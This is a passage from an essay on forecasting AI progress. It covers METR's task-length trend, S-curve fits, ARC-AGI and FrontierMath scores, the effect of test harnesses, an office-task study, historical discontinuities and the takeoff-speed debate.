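
Errors in the estimated task lengths have the same effect. METR thinks that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length, so a disproportionate share of the longest estimates are too high.

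The forecast of 3.2 hours is still too low under each of these changes. The error shrinks to a little over one doubling at 7.2 hours, and 3.2 is below even the bottom of METR's 95% range. But the measurements are too uncertain to support a doubling time based on the last two or three models. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, although the metric itself has no maximum.

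### The wall, and how reasoning models got past it

In late 2024, journalists reported that AI companies were getting smaller gains from larger models, and many commentators said progress had stalled. People said so again in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many users.

METR's data partly support the first round of claims. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, the horizon grew from 3.5 to 5 minutes, about half a doubling in 14 months. At the long-run rate, it would have doubled twice. Then OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which METR measured at about 40 minutes in December 2024, three doublings in seven months.

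Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts to see what had changed.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4, 31 failures | o1, 32 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Reasoned or calculated wrongly | 6 | 7 |
| Planned badly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The samples aren't directly comparable, since o1 was failing at harder tasks. Still, the drop in repeated failures suggests that o1 was better at recovering from its mistakes, which matters most on long tasks.

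The leap also looks larger when measured in minutes than in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. A small improvement in ability can therefore move a model's time horizon through most of that range, and o1's gain lies largely within it. This also makes the earlier pause look worse, because GPT-4o's time horizon had barely increased in a range where increases should have been easy.

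Outside that range, Fithian found the relationship close to linear, so later growth is harder to dismiss. Growth in this metric did not stall in 2025. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling every 113 days. Whatever its users felt, GPT-5, released in the middle of this period, had a horizon more than three quarters longer than o3's four months earlier.

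People who said in 2024 that AI had hit a wall were probably right that one method was yielding smaller gains, at least for what companies were willing to spend, but they were wrong to conclude that AI would stop improving. They could not have predicted reasoning models from METR's chart for early 2024.

### An S-curve with a ceiling near three hours

An exponential curve and the lower half of an S-curve look almost the same. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its turning point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed on 6 June 2025. They offered this as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

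An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, where growth starts to slow. On the old suite, METR had measured 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 for Grok 4 that July, so the curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June. That puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

The S-curve failed as a forecast because models had already passed its ceiling when Ge and colleagues published it. The data behind the fit stop at a model from 19 November 2025. In December, two months before publication, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart at 289 minutes on the same suite. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling, and even the low end of its range is over five hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result for Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours.

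It failed largely because Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons in plain units of time, while METR fits their logarithms. If one model's horizon is 2 seconds and the curve gives 1 minute, the curve is wrong by a factor of 30 but misses by only 58 seconds. If another model's horizon is 173 minutes and the curve gives 163, it is wrong by 6% but misses by ten minutes. Because the fit minimises squared errors, the second miss counts about 100 times as much as the first. The few models from 2025 therefore determine the shape of the curve. A rough reconstruction from the turning point and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon puts GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at under ten seconds, although METR had measured more than five minutes on that suite.

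Plain hours are a defensible choice. An employer may care more about how many hours of work a model can take over than about the percentage increase, and Fithian's results show that equal ratios aren't equal steps in difficulty either. But the early years are essential for telling an exponential from an S-curve, and the fit in hours gives them almost no weight. METR rejects S-curves for a related reason. It sees no sign of slowing, and when the data cover only the lower part of the curve, small changes in the data can shift the estimated ceiling enormously.

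The more interesting proposal in the paper treats a model's horizon as a product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where "base" and "reasoning" each follow their own S-curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without such training. If base ability levels off at ten minutes while reasoning gradually multiplies it by 20, the horizon climbs to 200 minutes and then stops. Someone who saw only the total could mistake the two waves for one exponential. Kurzweil said much the same about computer hardware, but he expected another technology to follow each time. Ge and colleagues see no guarantee of that.

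The paper's fit puts the turning point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Its projections stay close to METR's old exponential trend until about July 2026, so Opus 4.6 probably exceeded them too. The fitted model allows progress to speed up when a new technology arrives, and METR's chart does seem to show such a speed-up. A theorem in the same paper is less helpful here because it applies to the product of several S-curves that all grow from the start. Growth in that product slows each time one of the curves levels off, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter.

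If the two-wave account is right, a forecaster has to predict the next invention and can't do that from the curve. Inventions don't always change the rate of progress. Chess programs got stronger at a fairly steady rate through a series of improvements, while convolutional networks made errors in the ImageNet contest fall about four times as fast.

Others have proposed that growth is faster than exponential. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) presents a statistical test for this but applies it only to simulated data. The test checks for a positive third derivative, meaning that acceleration is increasing. Ordinary exponential growth also has a positive third derivative, so passing the test wouldn't show that doubling times are shrinking.

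### Epoch's Capabilities Index

METR's chart depends on one collection of tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index, linking them through the models they have in common. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's results on both help to place A and C on the same scale. As with Elo ratings, only the differences between scores are meaningful.

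Using data up to December 2025, Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Similarly, horizons on METR's old suite have grown 1.8 times as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. This agreement is some evidence that the speed-up isn't specific to METR's tasks, although both measures cover many of the same models and are weighted towards work that a computer can mark.

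April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released a preview of o1. A bend in noisy data can't be dated exactly, so reasoning models may still be the main cause, but the timing doesn't prove it.

There may have been a second speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's report of 5 November 2026, which followed an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI systems helping with the research.

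This result depends on models that outsiders can't use. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that develops its own successors), Anthropic's public models alone could reasonably suggest a single step up at Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after it. Including the internal models rules out that reading. An outsider who extrapolates from released products therefore has incomplete data, and may not be able to tell a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration until months later.

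### Whose hours the chart counts

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care that had gone into the tasks but objected to the vertical axis, calling human working time a flawed measure of how hard a problem is for a machine. Moravec's comparison of arithmetic with walking illustrates the concern, since the tasks that take people longest aren't always the hardest for computers. Within METR's suite, human working time works fairly well as a measure. It explained 83% of the variation in models' average success rates, though Fithian's flat stretch between two and 30 minutes is an exception.

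It is harder to say what these task lengths mean for other work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the sample of human testers as small and biased, and the tasks as unrealistic: a computer can score them automatically, they involve nobody else, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Kwa and colleagues had already acknowledged most of the differences between their tasks and real work. They rated their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones.

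METR also tested models on problems from its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these problems as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore compares its tasks to the work of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. If the same range applied to other work, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take someone who knows the project well between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

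Internal figures from OpenAI fit that range. The company's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) completed real research tasks in 2026.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Drawing a curve like METR's through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. These estimates are rough, because two points are too few to fit a curve reliably and the March value lies outside the range of the data. The implied doubling time of about five months is fairly close to METR's trends, but the horizon itself is much shorter than what METR had measured in February.

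Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He looks at the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, which grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. The 80% threshold is the more useful one for a company that can't check every result. Success also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

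METR has since expanded its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents the new results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the suite now includes far longer tasks and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reasoning models learn from problems with checkable answers, and companies have no comparable way to check whether a research direction was a good choice. A doubling time measured on programming tasks therefore gives little idea of when models will make such choices well.

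## Puzzle tests beaten in months and office tasks improving gradually

Some tests with a maximum score show much more abrupt progress than METR's chart. Between late 2024 and September 2026, AI models went from near zero to near the maximum score on several tests designed to be hard for them. Their success rate on ordinary office tasks rose by less than one percentage point a month over part of the same period.

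### Coloured grids with a hidden rule

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether programs could work out something new instead of recalling what they had learned. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and has its own rule for turning the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to another grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds a puzzle. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests.

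Language models made almost no progress on these puzzles for four years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute.

Other kinds of program had not stalled as much. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. In 2024 an entry reached 53.5% using a neural network that kept training during the test. The contests used a different hidden set of puzzles, so the percentages are only roughly comparable with o3's. Still, a rise from 20% to 53.5% to 75.7% is much less abrupt than one from 5% to 75.7%.

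The date of the breakthrough also depends on the budget. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) puts the cost of o3's 75% score at $200 a puzzle. Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got the same score for $0.49 a puzzle, about 400 times less. Contest entrants could spend only $50 on 120 puzzles, so they could not have afforded o3.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. A puzzle might combine several rules, or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average. The best models scored under 5% at first. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle, so rapid improvement was already visible. In July 2026, about 16 months after the test's release, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's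 Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

People don't solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle they attempt, though the foundation describes the test as 100% solvable by people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 62% success rate across 13,405 human attempts. Models therefore passed the average human success rate well before they reached 90%.

Some of the gain may come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like those in the test, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both tests, intentionally or not. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, it noticed the model calling the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained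 only numbers and never named the test. This is good evidence that the model had learned from ARC-AGI material, though it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the grids with 135 small games. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had completed.

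A model's score on a level is (h / a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful human player took and a is the number the model took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The score for a level is capped slightly above 100%. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the total and the last for five fifteenths. A model must finish each level to reach the next.

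These rules can turn a moderate, steady improvement in skill into a leap in the score, as all-or-nothing marking of long calculations can. Suppose a model plays as efficiently as the human baseline and has the same chance of passing each of five levels. Its expected score is 12% if that chance is 50%, 46% if it is 80%, and 69% if it is 90%. The squaring has a similar effect, since halving the number of actions quadruples the score.

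Opus 4.6 led the first official ARC-AGI-3 table with 0.5%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that the record then rose to 1.5% with Opus 4.8 and 7.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The lowest scores are not very informative. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists Opus 4.6 at 0.25% and GPT-5.4 at 0.26% at the launch, but the published figures were 0.5% and 0.2% after the foundation revised its scoring rules.

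The leap probably came mainly from models understanding more of the games, rather than from the squaring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The test's designers had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

### How much the harness contributes

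To play a game, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it the board, passes on its moves and controls what information it retains. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 keeps the notes a model writes in its replies but discards its private reasoning after every move.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh on each turn because its earlier reasoning was not kept. The model also lost its oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

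The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5 got that score on hidden games, which the foundation deliberately made harder than the public ones, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better.

Astra gained even more from a harness with these settings, reaching 99.9%.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory settings |
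|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra does better with no extra reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. TNW also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which it had made itself, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because those scores come from different harnesses. With the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

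The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies. The second harness seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer and objects only to harnesses built for the test. If he is right, GPT-5.6 Sol was already considerably better at these games than its official score suggested, and part of Astra's apparent leap had happened earlier.

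Astra's best standard run cost about $475 a game across the 55 games in the hidden set, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried, plus a bonus for finishing. The test also has a contest in which programs must run offline on one graphics processor for nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). Contest scores and Astra's scores measure different aspects of what AI can do.

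### FrontierMath's hardest problems

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 50 research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98%.

In the meantime, in June 2026, Epoch had issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for a correct solution if the official answer is wrong, so the corrections probably raised the score a perfect solver could reach. But they can't explain most of the rise from 5% to 98%, because a model that solved only two or three problems out of 50 is unlikely to have solved many of the faulty ones.

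### Six thousand tasks from ordinary jobs

The best evidence of gradual progress comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), in which experienced workers judged how well language models do parts of their jobs. The MIT FutureTech researchers started from the US Department of Labor's list of 18,786 job tasks. They used GPT-4 to pick those where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left nearly two thirds of the list. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of each task.

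The study covers 6,648 of these tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 meant that the answer met the job's minimum standard and a manager would accept it without changes. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored 7 or higher. Half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

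On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates on tasks of other lengths rose at a similar pace. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, in contrast to a crashing wave, in which models suddenly go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on tasks of a particular length.

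### Why task length can double in months while failures halve in years

In the same study, the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, slightly faster than even METR's 89 days. This seems to contradict the study's other finding, that the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

Both follow from one formula. The researchers work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds are 0 at 50% success, 0.41 at 60% and 1.39 at 80%. For the best models they find

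log-odds = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(minutes) + 0.411 × years since January 2023.

Making a task ten times as long therefore subtracts 0.308, and a year of progress adds 0.411. A year of progress thus offsets 1.33 tenfold increases in length (0.411 ÷ 0.308), or a factor of about 22. That is 4.4 doublings a year, or one every 2.7 months.

But adding 0.411 to the log-odds raises a 60% success rate only to 69%. Reaching 80% takes 2.4 years. By this formula, models that succeeded on 60% of 90-minute tasks in mid-2024 would be followed 15 months later by models that succeeded on 60% of 70-hour tasks. Yet the newer models would succeed on only 71% of the 90-minute tasks. The task length at which models reach 80% success never rose above about five minutes.

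The two speeds differ so much because of the slope, the amount by which the log-odds of success fall when a task becomes ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.27 when they pool all 41 models. The table compares a model with that slope to one with a slope of 2. Both start with 60% success on one-hour tasks, then improve until they handle any task as well as they used to handle one a tenth as long.

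| Task length | Slope 0.27, before | After | Slope 2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 72% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 66% | 60% | 92% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 60% | 17% | 60% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 53% | 3% | 17% |

At the flatter slope, the improvement adds six or seven percentage points to the success rate at every task length. At the steeper slope, it hardly changes the success rate on very short tasks but would raise it from 27% to 73% on ten-hour tasks. Someone who does ten-hour tasks for a living would see the AI as a slightly better assistant in the first case and a sudden competitor in the second, even though task length grew tenfold in both.

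The steep slope is realistic for METR's tasks, where the gap between models' 50% and 80% horizons corresponds to slopes of about 1.8 to 2.3. Mertens and colleagues got a slope of 1.08 when they fitted METR's data, perhaps because a single curve fitted to strong and weak models together is flatter than the curve for any one model. That is still four times the slope they found in their own data.

The time a task takes to go from 20% success to 80% depends on both the slope and the doubling time. In the office study, this takes almost seven years. With a slope of 2, it would take 2.6 years at METR's older doubling time of 207 days, and 13 months at 89 days. Doubling times from tests with different slopes therefore shouldn't be compared directly. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates, and they note that even a negligible improvement produces a very short doubling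 time when the curve is nearly flat.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen even faster. They aren't strictly success rates, but converting them to log-odds gives a rough comparison. On that scale, the four steps from 0.5% to 62.7% are 1.1, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4, so the rise looks fairly regular rather than like a long failure followed by a breakthrough. But the steps add up to 5.8 in less than six months, and the office tasks would take 14 years to gain as much.

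### Why the office curve is so flat

Longer tasks are harder mainly if each step depends on the one before, so that a single mistake ruins the result. Many long job tasks may not be like that. A ten-page report, for example, can be acceptable with one weak paragraph. Mertens and colleagues suggest that success rates fall more steeply with length on METR's tasks partly because those tasks have definite right answers.

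The type of job can't be the whole explanation. METR's tasks come mostly from software, yet the slope in the office study is only 0.29 even for computer and mathematical occupations. The format of the test may matter more. Workers estimated that the computer and mathematical tasks would take them 20 hours on average, but the models answered each one in a single reply of no more than 700 words. A short reply probably leaves out much of what could go wrong in 20 hours of work. The researchers point out that the word limit could also have made the curve steeper by hurting the models on long tasks, but most replies were well below the limit.

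Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve. To turn a true slope of 1.08 into 0.27, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which the researchers consider implausible. Errors that large do seem unlikely, but smaller ones could account for some of the difference.

### What the office study could miss

The researchers chose tasks in a way that makes sudden progress harder to find. They first used GPT-4 to filter out tasks where it predicted language models would be of little use, which are the tasks where a model is most likely to go from useless to competent. Each remaining example had to contain all the necessary information and require only a text reply. The study therefore mostly excludes jobs that involve finding the right files, using several programs or going back to a client with questions.

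Averages can also hide sudden changes in individual tasks. A rise in the average success rate from 60% to 70% could mean that every task became slightly more reliable, or that one task in ten went from certain failure to certain success. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks were closer to the second pattern. The office study had at most two examples of each task, and each went to five models, so we can't easily tell from it which pattern occurred. Progress might be gradual for the economy but sudden for a worker whose main task is among those that changed.

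The study included no models from 2026, although its ratings continued until July of that year. If the study's trend had held, the best models would have succeeded on about 79% of 90-minute tasks by the time Astra came out, but nobody has checked this. Mertens and colleagues extend the trend to 2030 and project success rates of 88% to 97% on most tasks. They treat that as the fast end of what is likely, because developers may not be able to keep increasing compute at the past rate.

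Another test of office work shows faster progress. OpenAI's GDPval has professionals compare AI work with human experts' work on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. According to Margondai and colleagues, the best model of 2025 matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the comparisons, roughly three times the rate of the previous generation. That implies a rise from about a sixth to nearly a half, or 1.6 in log-odds, which is at least three times the yearly rate in the MIT study. OpenAI ran this test on its own models as well as others', and the graders often disagreed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AI always improves slowly at office tasks.

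### Uneven ability on similar tasks

A model's success on one task often doesn't tell us how it will do on a similar one, so a few good tests may not be enough to follow progress. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for a few ARC-AGI-3 games, then tried the harnesses on other games. With one such harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another game.

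Witness, a private test designed by Guanghan Ning around interactive puzzle games much like those in ARC-AGI-3, shows a similar gap between new and familiar puzzles. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and did no better on Witness than two other models. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same type. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, but the Witness results can't establish what the training data contained.

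Progress has differed even more between puzzles and physical tasks. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. This fits Moravec's expectation that hand-eye coordination would come late.

Even within computer work, the same change of model can look like a leap on one test and a routine upgrade on another. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in the standard harness. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reports a rise from 65.7% to 72.6%, a gain about a ninth as large in log-odds. The time needed per OSWorld task, however, fell from roughly 75 minutes to 40.

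## Comparing the cases: where jumps come from and how well they were forecast

Some of these jumps were several years' worth of progress, while others look like jumps mainly because of how people measure progress. Where there is an earlier trend for comparison, the table gives the size of the jump in years of progress.

| Case | Metric and earlier trend | Largest jump | Likely cause | Did anyone forecast it? |
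|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Best program's Elo rating, up 40 to 50 points a year | 4 years, in 2008 | New test computers and a new program | Kurzweil dated the 1997 match win to within a year |
| AI winters | Speed of AI researchers' computers, flat near 1 MIPS for thirty years | No measured jump | Smaller budgets, and a preference for cheaper computers over faster ones | McDermott described the second winter in 1984 but thought it unlikely |
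| ImageNet, 2012 | Error rate, down 9% in the only year on record | 3 to 6 years, or 8 to 15 if the trend includes the runner-up of 2012 | An old method on new hardware, with enough labelled pictures | No known forecast |
| Go, 2015 to 2016 | Amateur ranks, up about one a year | A little over 5 years | New networks, more processors and a large team | Yamashita was one year early, while Coulom expected a decade or more |
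| Language models | Loss, falling smoothly with compute | About 2 years, for the Transformer | A new network design | OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss but not its exam results |
| Task length | METR's 50% time horizon, doubling every 207 days | 13 months ahead by February 2026 | Probably reasoning models | Some people suspected a speed-up but underestimated it |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Score, with no earlier trend | From 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months | Better models and a steep scoring rule | The designers expected models to stay inefficient for longer |
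| Office tasks | Share of acceptable answers, up about 10 points in 15 months | None found | | Projections run to 2030 |

The only jumps here that meet AI Impacts' ten-year standard for a discontinuity come from two of the ImageNet calculations that include the runner-up. But nobody can measure the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores in years of progress, and AI has recently advanced fastest on new tests like that one.

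### What produces a jump

Computers get faster gradually, so hardware produces a jump only when people change machines all at once. The Swedish chess testers did this when they replaced their computers, as did AlexNet's designers when they moved to graphics cards.

A surge of investment can have the same effect, as IBM's did in chess and DeepMind's in Go. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives a military example, the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was around one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, since it carried a small payload and couldn't hit a target smaller than a city.

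New methods often speed up later progress more than they raise the record at first. Superconductors lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. The first, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The record then rose gradually for decades, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of superconductor that worked at around 30 kelvin, not far above the trend. A related material passed 90 the following year, and by 1988 the record was about 125. AlexNet resembles the 1986 discovery because its lead was modest but much faster progress followed.

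A threshold can turn steady improvement into a leap. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight made the trip about four times as fast as the best liner. Aircraft had been gaining speed and range for 16 years, but this didn't affect the record until a plane could fly the whole distance. All-or-nothing scoring has the same effect on AI test results when a single wrong step makes the whole answer wrong.

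People who know the threshold can sometimes foresee the jump. A missile that coasts most of the way across the Atlantic has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots. In the 1950s, anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than planes could have worked out that the first missile to get across would be hundreds of years ahead of the speed trend. For most AI skills, nobody knows the equivalent threshold.

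Changing the test can produce a jump even when the AI stays the same. GPT-5's time horizon grew by about half when METR revised its tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed the memory settings. These jumps are the easiest to recognise, because anyone with access to the old system can run it under the new conditions.

### AI Impacts' survey of 37 trends

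The gun, the superconductors and the Atlantic crossings come from AI Impacts' survey of 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly put a trend more than 100 years ahead of schedule, and five more clearly put one 10 to 100 years ahead. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but Grace did not find them remarkable because the earlier data were too sparse or erratic.

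About a third of the trends (32%) contained at least one of the century-long jumps. Grace treats this figure as an upper bound at best for technologies in general, because AI Impacts selected trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities and had offered a bounty for suggestions. Four of the ten events also concern the speed of sending people, messages or weapons across the Atlantic, where a cable, plane or missile counted only once it could cover the whole distance.

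On average, each trend had 0.001 large jumps a year, so someone following 100 such trends for ten years would expect to see one. This rate is too high for technology in general because of how the trends were selected. But it may be too low for modern technology, since some records go back thousands of years and most of the jumps came after 1800.

Jumps were much more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other metrics. Counting the less certain cases, product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend and everything else averaged 0.7. A ship's owner wants cheap transport more than size, so one enthusiast can break the size record without improving what most customers pay for. Isambard Kingdom Brunel did so with the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Similarly, a developer may be able to break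 the record on some AI tests without making the product much more useful.

In 15 of the survey's trends the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuous jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, forecasters who see a jump should expect faster progress to follow. Progress did speed up after AlexNet, but not after the chess jump of 2008, after which the top Swedish rating barely moved for four years.

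### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

Large jumps supplied about 14% of the progress in AI Impacts' trends, and smaller steps made up the rest. This fits Robin Hanson's view that most of the value of innovation, including in AI, comes from many small advances. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the current dispute to a 2008 debate between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected an AI revolution to unfold over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky thought it could take between a few hours and a few years. They also disagreed about who would benefit. If progress comes in a few large jumps, the team that makes one could get far ahead of everyone else.

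Hanson proposes using citations to test whether machine learning advances in unusually large lumps. Citations follow much the same distribution in most academic fields, once you divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. If machine learning were lumpier than other fields, its citations should be more concentrated in a few papers, and he doubts that they are. As he acknowledges, the test fails if citations depend only on how an advance ranks within its field, because the distribution would then look the same however large the advances were. Small advances can also add up to a sudden result. The first atomic bomb needed a long series of improvements, none of which produced a nuclear explosion until engineers combined them.

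Yudkowsky's main objection is that people can nearly always fit a smooth curve to progress afterwards, but the curve didn't help them predict it beforehand. The essay illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it directly. The same tripling leads to a minor paper in the year the IQ goes from 5 to 15 and changes society completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

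The essay also quotes an argument about OpenAI's GPT models, the predecessors of GPT-4. The commenter Matthew Barnett pointed out that they had mostly stayed on an existing trend in how well programs predict a standard collection of text. Gwern, another commenter, replied that such scores don't show at what level a model becomes useful. He also thought it was important news that the trend had continued at all, because each method eventually stops producing improvements and somebody has to find the next one.

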